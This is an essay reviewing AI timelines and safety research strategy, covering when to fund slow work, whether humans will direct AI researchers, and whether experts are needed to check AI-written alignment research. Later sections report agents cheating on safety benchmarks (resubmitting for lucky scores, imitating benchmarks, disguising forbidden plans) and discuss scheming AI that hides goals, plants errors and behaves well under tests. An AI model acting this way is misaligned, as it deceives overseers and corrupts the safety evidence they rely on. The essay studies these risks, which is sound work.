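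A funder, by contrast, would struggle to find projects that can usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two, but could scale up gradually over a decade. A slower takeoff also makes it more likely that funders will have a long period in which they can pay for almost any number of AIs that do research at about human level under human control. The paper therefore advises funders to focus on scenarios closer to 2035. Field-building needs both money and experienced people's time, so this advice supports paying for a new doctoral programme more clearly than it supports taking a senior researcher away from urgent work to teach in it.

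For the second kind of work, improving the future if there is no takeover, they tentatively favour 2045. Humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if it has longer to prepare, so improvements to what comes afterwards are more likely to matter. One counterargument they mention is that current AI may be unusually safe because it learns human values from human text, and a later method might lack that advantage. They also aren't sure that people could improve the future by more in 2045, because the safety community has close ties to today's leading companies and would probably have less influence over a government project or a Chinese one.

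### How much leverage it takes to change a career decision

In *Timelines to what?*, a post in the funder Coefficient Giving's newsletter, Multiplier, Trevor Levin applies leverage to one choice. Someone is considering a master's degree in public policy that would take up 2027 and 2028 and then make each year of work 40% more valuable until the end of 2036. If the person treats the end of 2033 as a deadline, getting the degree and going straight to work are equally valuable, because seven ordinary years equal five years at 1.4 times the value.

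Levin thinks a deadline is the wrong model, because people will make some of the most important decisions about AI before it passes any particular threshold and others afterwards. He takes rough figures from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who puts 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The degree makes no difference after 2036, so the comparison covers only the first 60%. Without the degree, the person's work counts for 60. With it, the person misses the 15 before 2029, but work in the remaining years counts for 1.4 × 45, or 63, so getting the degree is slightly better.

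He then adds leverage, multiplying the importance of the years before 2029 by three and that of the years after 2036 by a third. Rescaled to total 100%, the four periods hold 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The degree now loses, about 60 to 87. To break even, it would have to double the value of each later year instead of raising it by 40%.

The multiplier of three has a weak basis. Levin adapted it from the median answers to a somewhat different question in a 2024 internal survey, and says the numbers are quite possibly totally wrong. But on his other assumptions, the degree is the worse choice as long as work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years. The threshold is this low because two years of study add only 40% to the value of later work. If the degree tripled that value, it would still be the better choice with a multiplier of three.

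Levin doesn't conclude that nobody should study, and he isn't sure that the AI safety field's current division of effort is far from what his numbers imply. He considers a master's degree a fairly flexible investment because it still helps if the most important decisions haven't come by the end of 2029. Research aimed at a distant arrival date is more fragile because it depends on guessing what AI development will look like by then.

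### Can slow work wait until timelines prove long?

One objection is that everyone should do urgent work now and turn to slow projects once it is clear that there is time for them. On this view, only urgent work helps if AI arrives early, and the long-term work can be done later if AI arrives late. If correct, this objection would make the leverage estimates almost irrelevant.

Progress in AI strengthens this objection for some kinds of work. The LessWrong post *You should delay engineering heavy research* compares technical safety research to space travel, where a ship that leaves later with better engines may overtake one that left earlier. When AI tools improve quickly, a project that would take a year of programming now may take weeks later, so the post's author resolves not to start a bigger project without a clear reason to do it now. The argument does not depend on when transformative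 AI arrives, but it applies mainly to implementation, since the post notes that AI has improved more slowly at skills such as generating ideas.

Defenders of slow work reply that some of it has to happen in sequence and can't be sped up by later effort. A doctoral student can't finish in one year by having five supervisors, and she can't train students of her own before she has learned to do research. Better tools may not help much with this. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord pointed out that a researcher who hands a four-hour task to an AI misses the understanding she would have gained by doing it.

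Pausing field-building would also leave a growing field smaller after the pause ends. MacAskill and Taylor put the historical growth of the effective altruism community, from which much of the AI safety field came, at 10–25% a year. If a field growing at that rate stopped growing for three years and then resumed at the same pace, it would be 25–49% smaller at every later date than without the pause. The true loss would probably be smaller, because urgent projects also train people. MacAskill and Taylor expect a research community formed around short timelines to be able to move on to other problems if AI takes longer.

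Some ideas can also depend on earlier steps. Ord gives the example of the United States and the Soviet Union, which needed a way to prove that they were destroying nuclear bombers. Eventually someone thought of sawing the planes in half on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. He thinks people have ideas like this only after working on a problem for a long time, and that this one wasn't available until both governments had accepted that they would have to destroy weapons they had already built. Work on verifying an AI agreement may need a similar series of steps, and many of the people who call verification impossible have spent less than a day on it.

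Large numbers of AI researchers might make up for some of the lost time. How much depends on whether many researchers working at once can replace a few working for longer. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* distinguishes cases in which limits on this substitution have no effect, slow the explosion in technology that could follow automated research, or prevent it. If the limits are severe, adding AI researchers in 2032 won't replace five years of sequential work that nobody started in 2027. However, Epoch AI notes that each AI researcher could improve much faster than a human does, including in its judgement about which research to pursue. That could shorten the sequence of work itself. This possibility is a good reason to postpone research that AI may later do, but a much weaker reason to postpone building trust between governments or training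 human experts.

Another problem with the plan to wait is that the signal to stop waiting may come very late. Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to clear up before the events are upon us. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, for example, puts 28% on transformative AI arriving in the current presidential term and 35% on the next. If 2029 came without it, and he learned nothing else, the probability for the next term would rise to 35 out of 72, or 49%, and urgent work would look even more urgent. The four-year probability would not fall until January 2033, when it would be 35%, and someone waiting for that signal would have lost more than six years. In practice forecasters would learn a great deal in the meantime, and a long stall in AI progress could make it clear sooner that there was time.

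Waiting therefore makes sense for engineering-heavy research and other work that people can do quickly, such as writing a syllabus. It makes much less sense for doctorates, new research groups and international agreements, which planners have to decide on now, while the arrival date is still uncertain.

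## Will AI systems that do research still need people to choose what they study?

A researcher who starts a hard theoretical problem in 2027 may have only part of an answer when AI begins to do most research. Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), a short post on the forum LessWrong, that such partial answers keep much of their value because they help determine what the AI systems work on. If the obsolescence argument is right, however, her partial answer is worth almost nothing, because AI will solve the problem without it.

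### How an unfinished theory could direct AI researchers

Nesov accepts that some alignment research won't have time to become useful before takeoff, but argues that AI systems that can do research will need something to work on. People can only give them research directions that somebody has described clearly enough to follow, and research done now adds to those directions. Even a "hopelessly incomplete" agenda can serve as a prompt that points future AI systems at a problem and gives them what people already know about it. Without such agendas, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what matters.

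How well people can direct AI along a line of research, or choose between lines, depends on how well they already understand them. A document that defines a problem, explains why the obvious solutions fail and states what a good one would have to do leaves the AI much less to work out than a request to "make AI safe" does. Nesov concludes that people should make as much partial progress as they can in the years or months before takeoff, including on topics that would take humans alone decades to make practical.

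Nesov's main example is agent foundations, the theory of idealised agents. Researchers in this field ask what it would mean for a system to have goals, hold consistent beliefs and make good decisions, even when it reasons about itself or about others who can predict its behaviour. Nesov contrasts it with interpretability, which studies what happens inside a language model, and with AI control, which designs safeguards meant to work even if a model has harmful goals. Both more plausibly have short-term uses, so a planner with short timelines would normally cut agent foundations first.

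Suppose a theorist spends two years working out why three standard definitions of a goal fail for an agent that can rewrite itself, and she still has no better definition when AI begins to do research. An AI with her notes can skip those three definitions. The people running it also know that the question is worth asking and what a wrong answer looks like.

Unlike hedging, none of this depends on long timelines, because Nesov's argument concerns the residual value r and not the survival probability S. One way to estimate r here is to multiply three factors:

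- the chance that somebody assigns AI researchers to the agenda
- the chance that those AI researchers are capable and trustworthy enough to do the work
- the share of the finished project's value that the human notes would then contribute

With invented values of 50%, 60% and one third, r is 0.1. Nesov's critics dispute all three.

### Who has to want the research

Nikola Jurkovic, in the top-rated comment on the post, agreed that people might do research now so that AI can finish it later, but he thought this would call for different priorities. He argued that whoever controls the AI workforce, either the company's leaders or AI systems they defer to, has to want the agenda pursued. If the leaders don't respect a line of research, their agents probably won't work on it, and the human work will probably be wasted. Jurkovic therefore wanted researchers to focus on building credibility and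 a widely accepted account of how their research would reduce risk. He thought an unpopular agenda might still be pursued if AI agents saw its value and persuaded the leaders, or if the agents had so much freedom that they needed no permission.

His other condition concerns jobs. For a time, AI agents may be very good at carrying out research but not at managing it, and companies may want human experts to supervise large numbers of them. People without recognised credentials or good relations with the companies are less likely to get those jobs.

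Agent foundations would have trouble meeting the first condition, since its advocates can't point to a product or a benchmark that it has improved. Theorists who hope that a company will finish their work would also be competing for a small share of its AI labour. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic reported that in one week of July 2026 it gave safety work about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part that AI itself was driving. Anthropic cautioned that computing power is an imperfect measure, because safety research can take a lot of time but little computing power. This is especially true of theory.

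### Could outsiders run the agents themselves?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought Jurkovic was wrong to focus on company leaders. In his reply under Nesov's post, he argued that no company has a lasting lead and that the most advanced methods don't stay private for long. If even one leading company keeps selling access as companies did in 2025, he reasoned, outside researchers can use nearly the best models for their own agendas, whatever the leaders think. He concluded that these researchers should learn to use AI researchers productively instead of lobbying executives.

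Lucas Teixeira answered that the companies still control the computing power. Once automated research works, he expected them to devote more of it to their own projects than to paying customers, which would leave outside efforts uncompetitive. He also argued that finishing an alignment project sooner doesn't help if dangerous AI arrives sooner still. Wentworth replied that at least five companies had plenty of computing power, and that different firms would naturally specialise in developing models or using them because the two take different skills. He doubted that computing power would limit alignment research at all.

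Thane Ruthenis gave reasons companies might stop selling their best models. A model that is very useful for cyberattacks could bring lawsuits and political pressure. If a model can run a business, its developer might earn more by using it to start new companies than by selling access. Companies might also sell only to large, wealthy customers whose identities they had checked. Even a short delay in release could matter if progress accelerates, because a 90-day lag could become as large as the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models released four years apart.

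So far the evidence from 2026 favours Ruthenis on the very best models. The Indian Express reports that the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic came from unreleased internal models, three of which finished training between July and October. Staff who used the most capable one said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These self-reports are probably exaggerated, but they suggest that a few months' delay makes a real difference. At METR's estimated pace, six months of progress at Anthropic equals nearly a year at the earlier rate. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who notes that the acceleration shows up only when analysts count the internal models.

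Security concerns have also restricted access, as Ruthenis predicted. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company required even its own researchers to run the model in more secure environments. The following week, use of Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training and experiments that OpenAI analysed, and other models used about 85% of the freed capacity. These figures are partial, but they fit Teixeira's expectation that companies will find internal uses for spare computing power.

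Wentworth was right, however, that companies would keep selling strong models. OpenAI announced in September that selected organisations would get Astra first and ChatGPT subscribers soon afterwards, with its full hacking abilities limited to a small group of testers. That restriction matters little to a theorist studying idealised agents, for whom cost is a bigger obstacle. By mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 of AI output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively. Theory may need less because it involves fewer experiments, but an independent researcher would need a substantial grant to match the median.

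Outsiders with funding can therefore probably continue a neglected agenda at a modest scale, using models a few months behind the best. This makes the leaders' approval less essential than Jurkovic thought, but still valuable.

### How much is a half-finished agenda worth?

Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter on Nesov's post, agreed that half-finished work on decision theory is probably better than nothing for a future AI researcher, but asked how much better and what other work it would displace. He guessed that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. If AI arrives within months or a few years, deep theory would take time away from testing existing models, monitoring them or working on governance, and he was highly sceptical that theory would be the better use of that time.

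He didn't derive the factor of ten, but it implies that r is about 0.1. Someone who is 90% sure that AI will arrive before a project produces results would expect the project to keep 19% of its value, so it would need to be about five times as good as the urgent alternative, not ten. Nesov's argument strengthens the case for such projects even at his critic's estimate, but not enough to make agent foundations a sensible default for people who could do urgent work well.

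Charbel-Raphaël also worried about passing on bad ideas. If current work on agent foundations is fundamentally mistaken, giving it to AI systems that do research could entrench the mistakes. In that case, people might do better to give less but higher-quality guidance, perhaps on methods or verification. The risk is greater with an AI that follows instructions closely, which might spend enormous effort on a mistaken premise that an AI with good judgement would probably notice. Theorists can reduce the risk by recording their doubts and failed attempts along with their conclusions.

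Another commenter suspected that people and AI might need different approaches, so that what looks promising to one would not suit the other. If so, the most useful things to give AI systems are information about whether an approach can work at all and a way to check the results, though checking raises its own problems.

Charbel-Raphaël's last objection was that the argument might be motivated reasoning. Researchers who have spent years on theory naturally look for reasons it still matters, and Nesov's argument is one. That is a good reason to examine the argument carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is correct.

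One commenter raised a deeper objection, arguing that the AI people want as a research assistant will itself be misaligned, and that AI becomes harder to correct as it becomes more powerful. An AI with harmful goals could ignore the human research agenda or sabotage it. At the other extreme, an AI that is both wise and well-intentioned might choose good research directions without help. Human agendas therefore matter most when AI is trustworthy enough to follow them but not wise enough to do without them. A commenter called TAG pointed out that current systems have few independent goals, which is some evidence that this middle range exists, though nobody knows how long it would last.

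### The case against leaving safety research to the end

*“Endgame safety” for AGI*, by Steven Byrnes, argues against leaving safety work for human researchers to do later. Byrnes uses "endgame safety" for work that people do in the last moments before, or even after, others are experimenting with AI that could get irreversibly out of control. Some of this work is unavoidable, since nobody can test a system's source code for bugs before the code exists. But people sometimes infer that effort should move from the present to the endgame, because researchers will know more by then. Someone who expects to have AI researchers soon might similarly conclude that safety work can wait for them.

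Byrnes thinks those researchers will also be short of time, because if they don't deploy their AI soon, someone less careful probably will. He also thinks hiring ten times as many people won't make the work go ten times as fast, and rapid hiring brings in people who know less or need training. Research and teaching done now will increase the number of people who are ready. Early results can also influence the kind of AI that companies build, which is harder later because a safer design will struggle to catch up once a rival is nearly complete.

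Seeing a problem firsthand may not be enough to solve it. A researcher studying a deceptive prototype might apply a fix that only makes it better at avoiding detection, or she might find that the whole approach has to be abandoned when it is too late to start again.

AI labour removes some of these obstacles. A company can copy an AI researcher instead of hiring, and fast AI researchers may finish conceptual work sooner. Winning people over is harder to speed up. Byrnes notes that new ideas can take years to gain broad acceptance, and that evolution and plate tectonics seem to have gained it only after a generation of stubborn opponents died. This makes Jurkovic's first condition harder to meet at the last moment. An executive who first hears of agent foundations in 2028 would have to be convinced within months, while competitors press ahead.

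If a research agenda takes ten years to gain acceptance and transformative AI arrives in two, a campaign that starts now for a new agenda will be too late. Only agendas that already have some standing are likely to get a share of a company's AI labour.

One commenter on Byrnes's post disagreed, suggesting that an earlier endgame might be better. If three companies had the best models and one of them, Anthropic, focused largely on safety, the commenter reasoned, about a third of automated research might go to safety. Two years later, with more companies that cared less, the share might be an eighth. Anthropic's own figures of 6% and 12% suggest that the first guess was much too high, although they measure computing power rather than research. The companies' priorities can matter more than which of them is ahead.

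### Who sets research priorities in 2026

At the two companies that have published figures, people still choose what AI systems study. On 6 September OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had achieved its goal of an automated research intern, meaning AI that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person several days. OpenAI's staff still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

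Most of the change has been in carrying out the work. Before June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every human one. OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output using Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks, which separates deciding what to work on from designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the output. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the share is measured by the amount of text, and a decision takes far less text than a program. Agents also needed at least one human intervention in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

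Eleven days later, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which rates research tasks from AL0, where AI has no involvement, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and that more than 90% was at AL3 or above. At AL3, AI does large parts of the work under close direction. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, an AI at AL5 would also identify the problem and decide what work it requires. Anthropic has not reached AL5 in any area it measured.

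Both sets of figures are self-reported, and each company has reasons to appear both advanced and in control. Mint describes the index as a prototype that Anthropic built from internal records such as Slack messages. METR's review is the closest thing to an outside check, and its findings are broadly consistent with the figures. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the review as showing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). However, Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence, and METR was not checking the index.

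If AL4 work keeps spreading, more research will start from a high-level prompt written by a person, as Nesov describes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, describes agents that studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

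Human judgement may not keep this role for long. Anthropic's staff collected 129 moments from research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models to suggest the next step at each one. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion in 51% of cases for the best model available in November 2025, and in 64% for the best model in April 2026. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If researchers take a wrong turn at one in four decisions, Claude would prefer the April model's choice about 31% of the time overall.

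Anthropic researchers draw a stronger conclusion from the trend. They argue that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that picking good problems may be just another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires. This is plausible for work that makes models more capable, where a benchmark soon shows whether a choice was good. It is less convincing for agent foundations, where there is no score to train on and a poor choice of problem might go unnoticed for years. AI will probably learn to choose well later in that field, so human direction should stay useful there for longer.

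This is a stronger reason to fund existing theorists than to recruit new ones. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 will have written little by 2029 and have few of the credentials that Jurkovic thinks supervisors will need. An experienced theorist could draw on years of work to set out the open problems, the failed approaches and the tests for a good answer within months. A funder who accepts both Nesov's argument and the shortest forecasts should therefore pay for that writing before new doctoral places.

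## Will research done by AI systems still need human experts to check it?

An AI company could soon ask its systems for a hundred papers on whether its next model is safe and have them within a week. If nobody at the company can tell which papers are sound, it will learn very little from them. On this argument, people who can check alignment research stay valuable even after AI can write it.

### Why alignment research is hard to check

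In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects that any AI able to escape human control could also do alignment research as well as the best human experts. Somebody will therefore probably have capable AI researchers for at least a short time before losing control. One of his main worries is that people will fail to get good work from these systems because they can't tell when the work is good.

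How hard research is to check depends on its type. Some projects aim to improve a number, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses, and a computer can measure whether it went up. Much of the rest resembles ordinary experimental science. Reviewers may disagree about whether an experiment was well designed or what its results mean, but further experiments can show who was right. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating such work in fields like physics and biology, and that they could also evaluate it when AI systems do it.

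He is less hopeful about conceptual research, meaning work that no experiment or proof can test before people have to rely on it. People can only judge it by thinking and arguing, as philosophers do, and their disagreements tend to last. In AI safety, this covers theories of how AI might become dangerous, overall safety strategies, and proposals for supervising systems that don't exist yet. One of his examples is the Google DeepMind plan by Shah and colleagues.

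Suppose an AI reports that a new training method halves how often a model lies. A researcher can check this by asking the model new questions. If the same AI writes sixty pages arguing that systems of a certain design will never develop long-term goals, she can look for gaps in the reasoning, but she can't observe systems that nobody has built. An error in the argument might go unnoticed until a company builds such a system.

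Carlsmith would automate the experimental work first and use it to get better at checking the conceptual work. AI systems could run huge numbers of experiments on tools for inspecting what happens inside a model and on ways of supervising AI, such as breaking a hard judgement into easier parts. He is cautiously optimistic that building a trustworthy AI researcher won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test, but he doesn't rule out that it will.

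### If the AI researcher is untrustworthy

People judge research partly by reading it and partly by what they know about whoever produced it. A reviewer who knows that a colleague tried her best doesn't have to search her paper for deliberate errors. A scheming AI, which hides harmful goals while it looks for a chance to gain power, weakens both kinds of evidence. It can hold back its best ideas or put errors where reviewers are least likely to look. It can also behave well in the tests researchers use to decide whether to trust it.

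Reviewers would then have to rely on the work alone. Carlsmith thinks this might be enough for experiments and formal proofs, but he is much less confident about conceptual work. He calls getting safety research from scheming AI very dangerous and would accept it only as a temporary measure.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that an AI can mislead its reviewers even without hidden goals. Training an AI to win human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they don't. AI may also make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an AI might write a test for scheming and call the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested.

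Combining results is harder still. Imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next model is safe. Together they make a strong case if they are independent, but not if all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave. Copies of one AI share their training, so they are more likely than ten separate human teams to make the same mistake. In most sciences later results eventually expose such errors, but in alignment an error might be discovered only after a company has deployed a dangerous model.

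### How experts graded AI-written papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how well agents do without a score to show whether they are succeeding. They took research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was trained on. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

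The agents did all the engineering except for one software bug that people had to patch. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the researchers who ran the study scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started from ideas much like the researchers' own, tried them on small hand-picked or synthetic datasets, and given up the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One agent then concluded that no method could work because the few it had tried had failed.

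AI reviewers did part of the experts' job. In fifteen rounds of revision, a separate reviewing agent never recommended accepting a draft, and its final reviews raised many of the flaws that Kirgis and colleagues raised later. However, it listed the fatal flaws alongside minor ones, and it usually gave a "weak reject" to work they thought was much worse. The agents revising the drafts added caveats instead of starting again, and they gave too much weight to an outside AI tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. Because the reviewing agent never saw a good paper, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether it was discerning or would have rejected anything.

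Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. GPT-5.6 Sol showed most of the same failings when given the tabular question, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of one model. But Anthropic had limited its stronger Fable 5 model's abilities in this kind of research, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test the best system available, and companies have trained better ones since.

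Kirgis and colleagues could grade only two papers because each took days of work by people who knew its exact question. The small sample is evidence of how much expert time checking requires.

### Safety problems that a computer can score

Agents do far better when a computer can score the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten known problems, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and giving in to "jailbreaks" that disguise a harmful request. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They invented training methods to raise small open models' scores on three to five benchmarks without damaging the models' general ability.

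The best methods reduced all ten problems. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents never saw and to models up to 4.7 times larger. In another early experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The result scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. The audit covered only those ten problems.

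Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the problems. The researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

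The contest was uneven, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The human researchers could not see how their ideas performed and revise them. The agents' result was inflated because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The contest also measured how well people invent methods, not how well they check them.

People had done much of the checking in advance by choosing the benchmarks. When agents optimised for a single benchmark, their gains did not generalise, so a careless choice would have produced high scores but little real improvement. Chen and colleagues propose the same division of labour for future research, with people building the tests, agents searching for methods, and people refining what the agents find. They add that agents have nothing to work on where no test exists, which is a serious gap if the most dangerous problems are new or rare.

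AI monitors did the routine checks. One read each method's code before it ran, and others searched the records afterwards for cheating. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. This rate counts only the cheating the monitors caught. In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, it had imitated the benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. The monitor that approved the code was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so the monitor and the agents may share blind spots, as Bowkis and colleagues would predict.

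### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a stricter form of automatic checking. A person or an AI can write a proof in the programming language Lean in enough detail for a computer to confirm every step. Around the start of August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented AI-generated results on ten long-standing open problems. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *1st August 2026* that OpenAI had also published Lean versions. He added that OpenAI had spent less than $2,000 on each problem but had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success.

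Those missing failures matter less for a proof than for an experiment, because a proof that passes Lean is valid no matter how many attempts came before it, while a training method that scores best out of 150 may owe part of its score to luck.

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many came with Lean proofs, which anyone can check by running Lean, without trusting the model or knowing the subject well. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors. To check these results, a specialist has to follow the entire argument. OpenAI had asked for expert feedback on an earlier batch of proof attempts and on how to evaluate reasoning at this level.

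When Lean accepts a proof, it confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that this statement means what the paper claims. The Lean AI formalization leaderboard, a public benchmark, divides the work the same way, with careful review of each new problem and automatic checking of the solutions. Reading a page of definitions is much quicker than reading a long proof, so one mathematician can check far more results.

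Most claims in alignment have no formal statement that a proof checker like Lean could verify. "This model will not deceive its users once it becomes more capable" can't be formalised, because nobody has a precise definition of deception that covers every case. Lean can check theorems about idealised agents, which is an advantage for the agent foundations research that Nesov wants to continue. But whether a real AI system resembles the idealised agent is a conceptual question, so experts would still have to argue about it.

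### When there is too much to read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that tried to double its engineers' output with AI. It covered 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a company's code, from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

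The company filled the gap mostly with automated review.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Human work increased, though these shares don't show it. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests, and the number that received a written human comment rose by roughly two thirds. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment.

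Neither the share of changes that developers later reversed nor the rate of quick follow-up fixes after AI-written changes rose. That suggests the company avoided a sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and long-term maintenance problems. The company was also unusually keen on AI, so other companies may move more slowly.

Mistakes are easier to notice in software than in alignment research, because customers complain when a program breaks. A flawed argument that a model is safe may go unnoticed until the model does something harmful. A company that treated its safety research the way this one treated its code would get less warning of its mistakes.

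### Which checks still need scarce experts

| What somebody has to check | What machines can already do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a formal proof is valid | Lean confirms every step | Confirm that the formal statement matches the claim |
| Whether a training method improves a measured behaviour | Benchmarks score it, and AI monitors catch some cheating | Choose the benchmarks and look for problems that nobody measures |
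| Whether an experimental paper is sound | AI reviewers find many of the flaws | Decide which flaws are fatal and whether the paper adds anything |
| Whether a body of evidence shows that a model is safe | Little that anyone can rely on | Nearly all of it, although people may do it badly |

Scarce experts are therefore needed mostly for the work in the last two rows. AI reviewers may take over much of the third. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if an AI could reliably judge the quality of research, developers could use its judgments to train better AI researchers. But this would bring back the problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe, because an AI trained to satisfy a reviewer learns to make the errors the reviewer misses. A developer would need some experts outside the training process to check whether the papers were improving or only getting better at passing the AI's review.

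Experts may also help train the AI. Carlsmith lists data scarcity among the reasons automated alignment research might fail. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent work and few people who can give good feedback. An expert who grades a hundred papers now could improve every later copy of the system, so her time may be more valuable before the AI takes over the work than afterwards.

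### Would people who start training now be ready?

The researchers Chen and colleagues recruited as experienced had worked in the field for 2.5 years on average. Someone who starts in early 2027 would reach that level of experience in mid-2029. On Ord's forecast, she has about a 90% chance of reaching it before transformative AI arrives. On the AI Futures Project's November forecast, she would probably reach it too late. She would also miss the early period, when companies are deciding how much of their safety research to hand over to AI systems.

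Years in the field are only a rough measure of the ability to check work. The researchers who graded the agents' papers for Kirgis and colleagues had spent months on the same questions, which helped them see immediately which flaws were fatal. This suggests that someone who already knows how to do research, such as a statistician or machine-learning researcher, might become a useful checker in one narrow area within a year, though nobody has tested this. An undergraduate would first need general research training, which takes much longer.

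For someone who accepts the shortest forecasts, the argument is a reason to support today's senior researchers and people who can move over from nearby fields, but it gives little reason to add doctoral places. Under a forecast like Ord's, it is a reason to add them too, because the graduates would probably finish while people were still checking AI's work.

Learning to check AI research may also get harder. He and colleagues cite research showing that mostly experienced developers can evaluate AI-written code, that access to AI widens the gap between them and beginners, and that long reliance on AI can erode the skill. If alignment research follows the same pattern, a student who lets agents run all her experiments may graduate unable to judge their work. To prepare students to check AI research, a doctorate would have to make them do some slow work by hand, even when it puts them behind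 their peers.

### Would a few experts be enough?

Suppose a specialist needs three working days to check one method properly. Checking all 1,601 attempts in the Chen study would take one person about 21 years, while checking only the ten winning methods would take six weeks. If machines can reduce the number of methods to check this much, a few dozen experts might be able to check a great deal of the research done by AI systems.

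Bowkis and colleagues note that when an AI picks out the most important papers, people avoid having to combine thousands of results but must rely on the AI's judgement about what matters. They suggest having an AI periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings. A separate AI would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone, and its success would show how much they had preserved. People would have far less to read, but nobody has shown that this works for safety evidence.

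Specialisation also raises the number of experts needed. A specialist in detecting deception may be no better than a newcomer at judging a proof about idealised agents. If alignment has fifteen areas and each needs at least three people so that disagreements come to light, the minimum is 45. Some of them should work outside the companies whose models they assess. That is still a small number, and the field probably has most of these people already. More experts would help most in areas with nobody qualified, or if they come from a different background, since Bowkis and colleagues list shared human biases among the reasons a safety assessment can go wrong.

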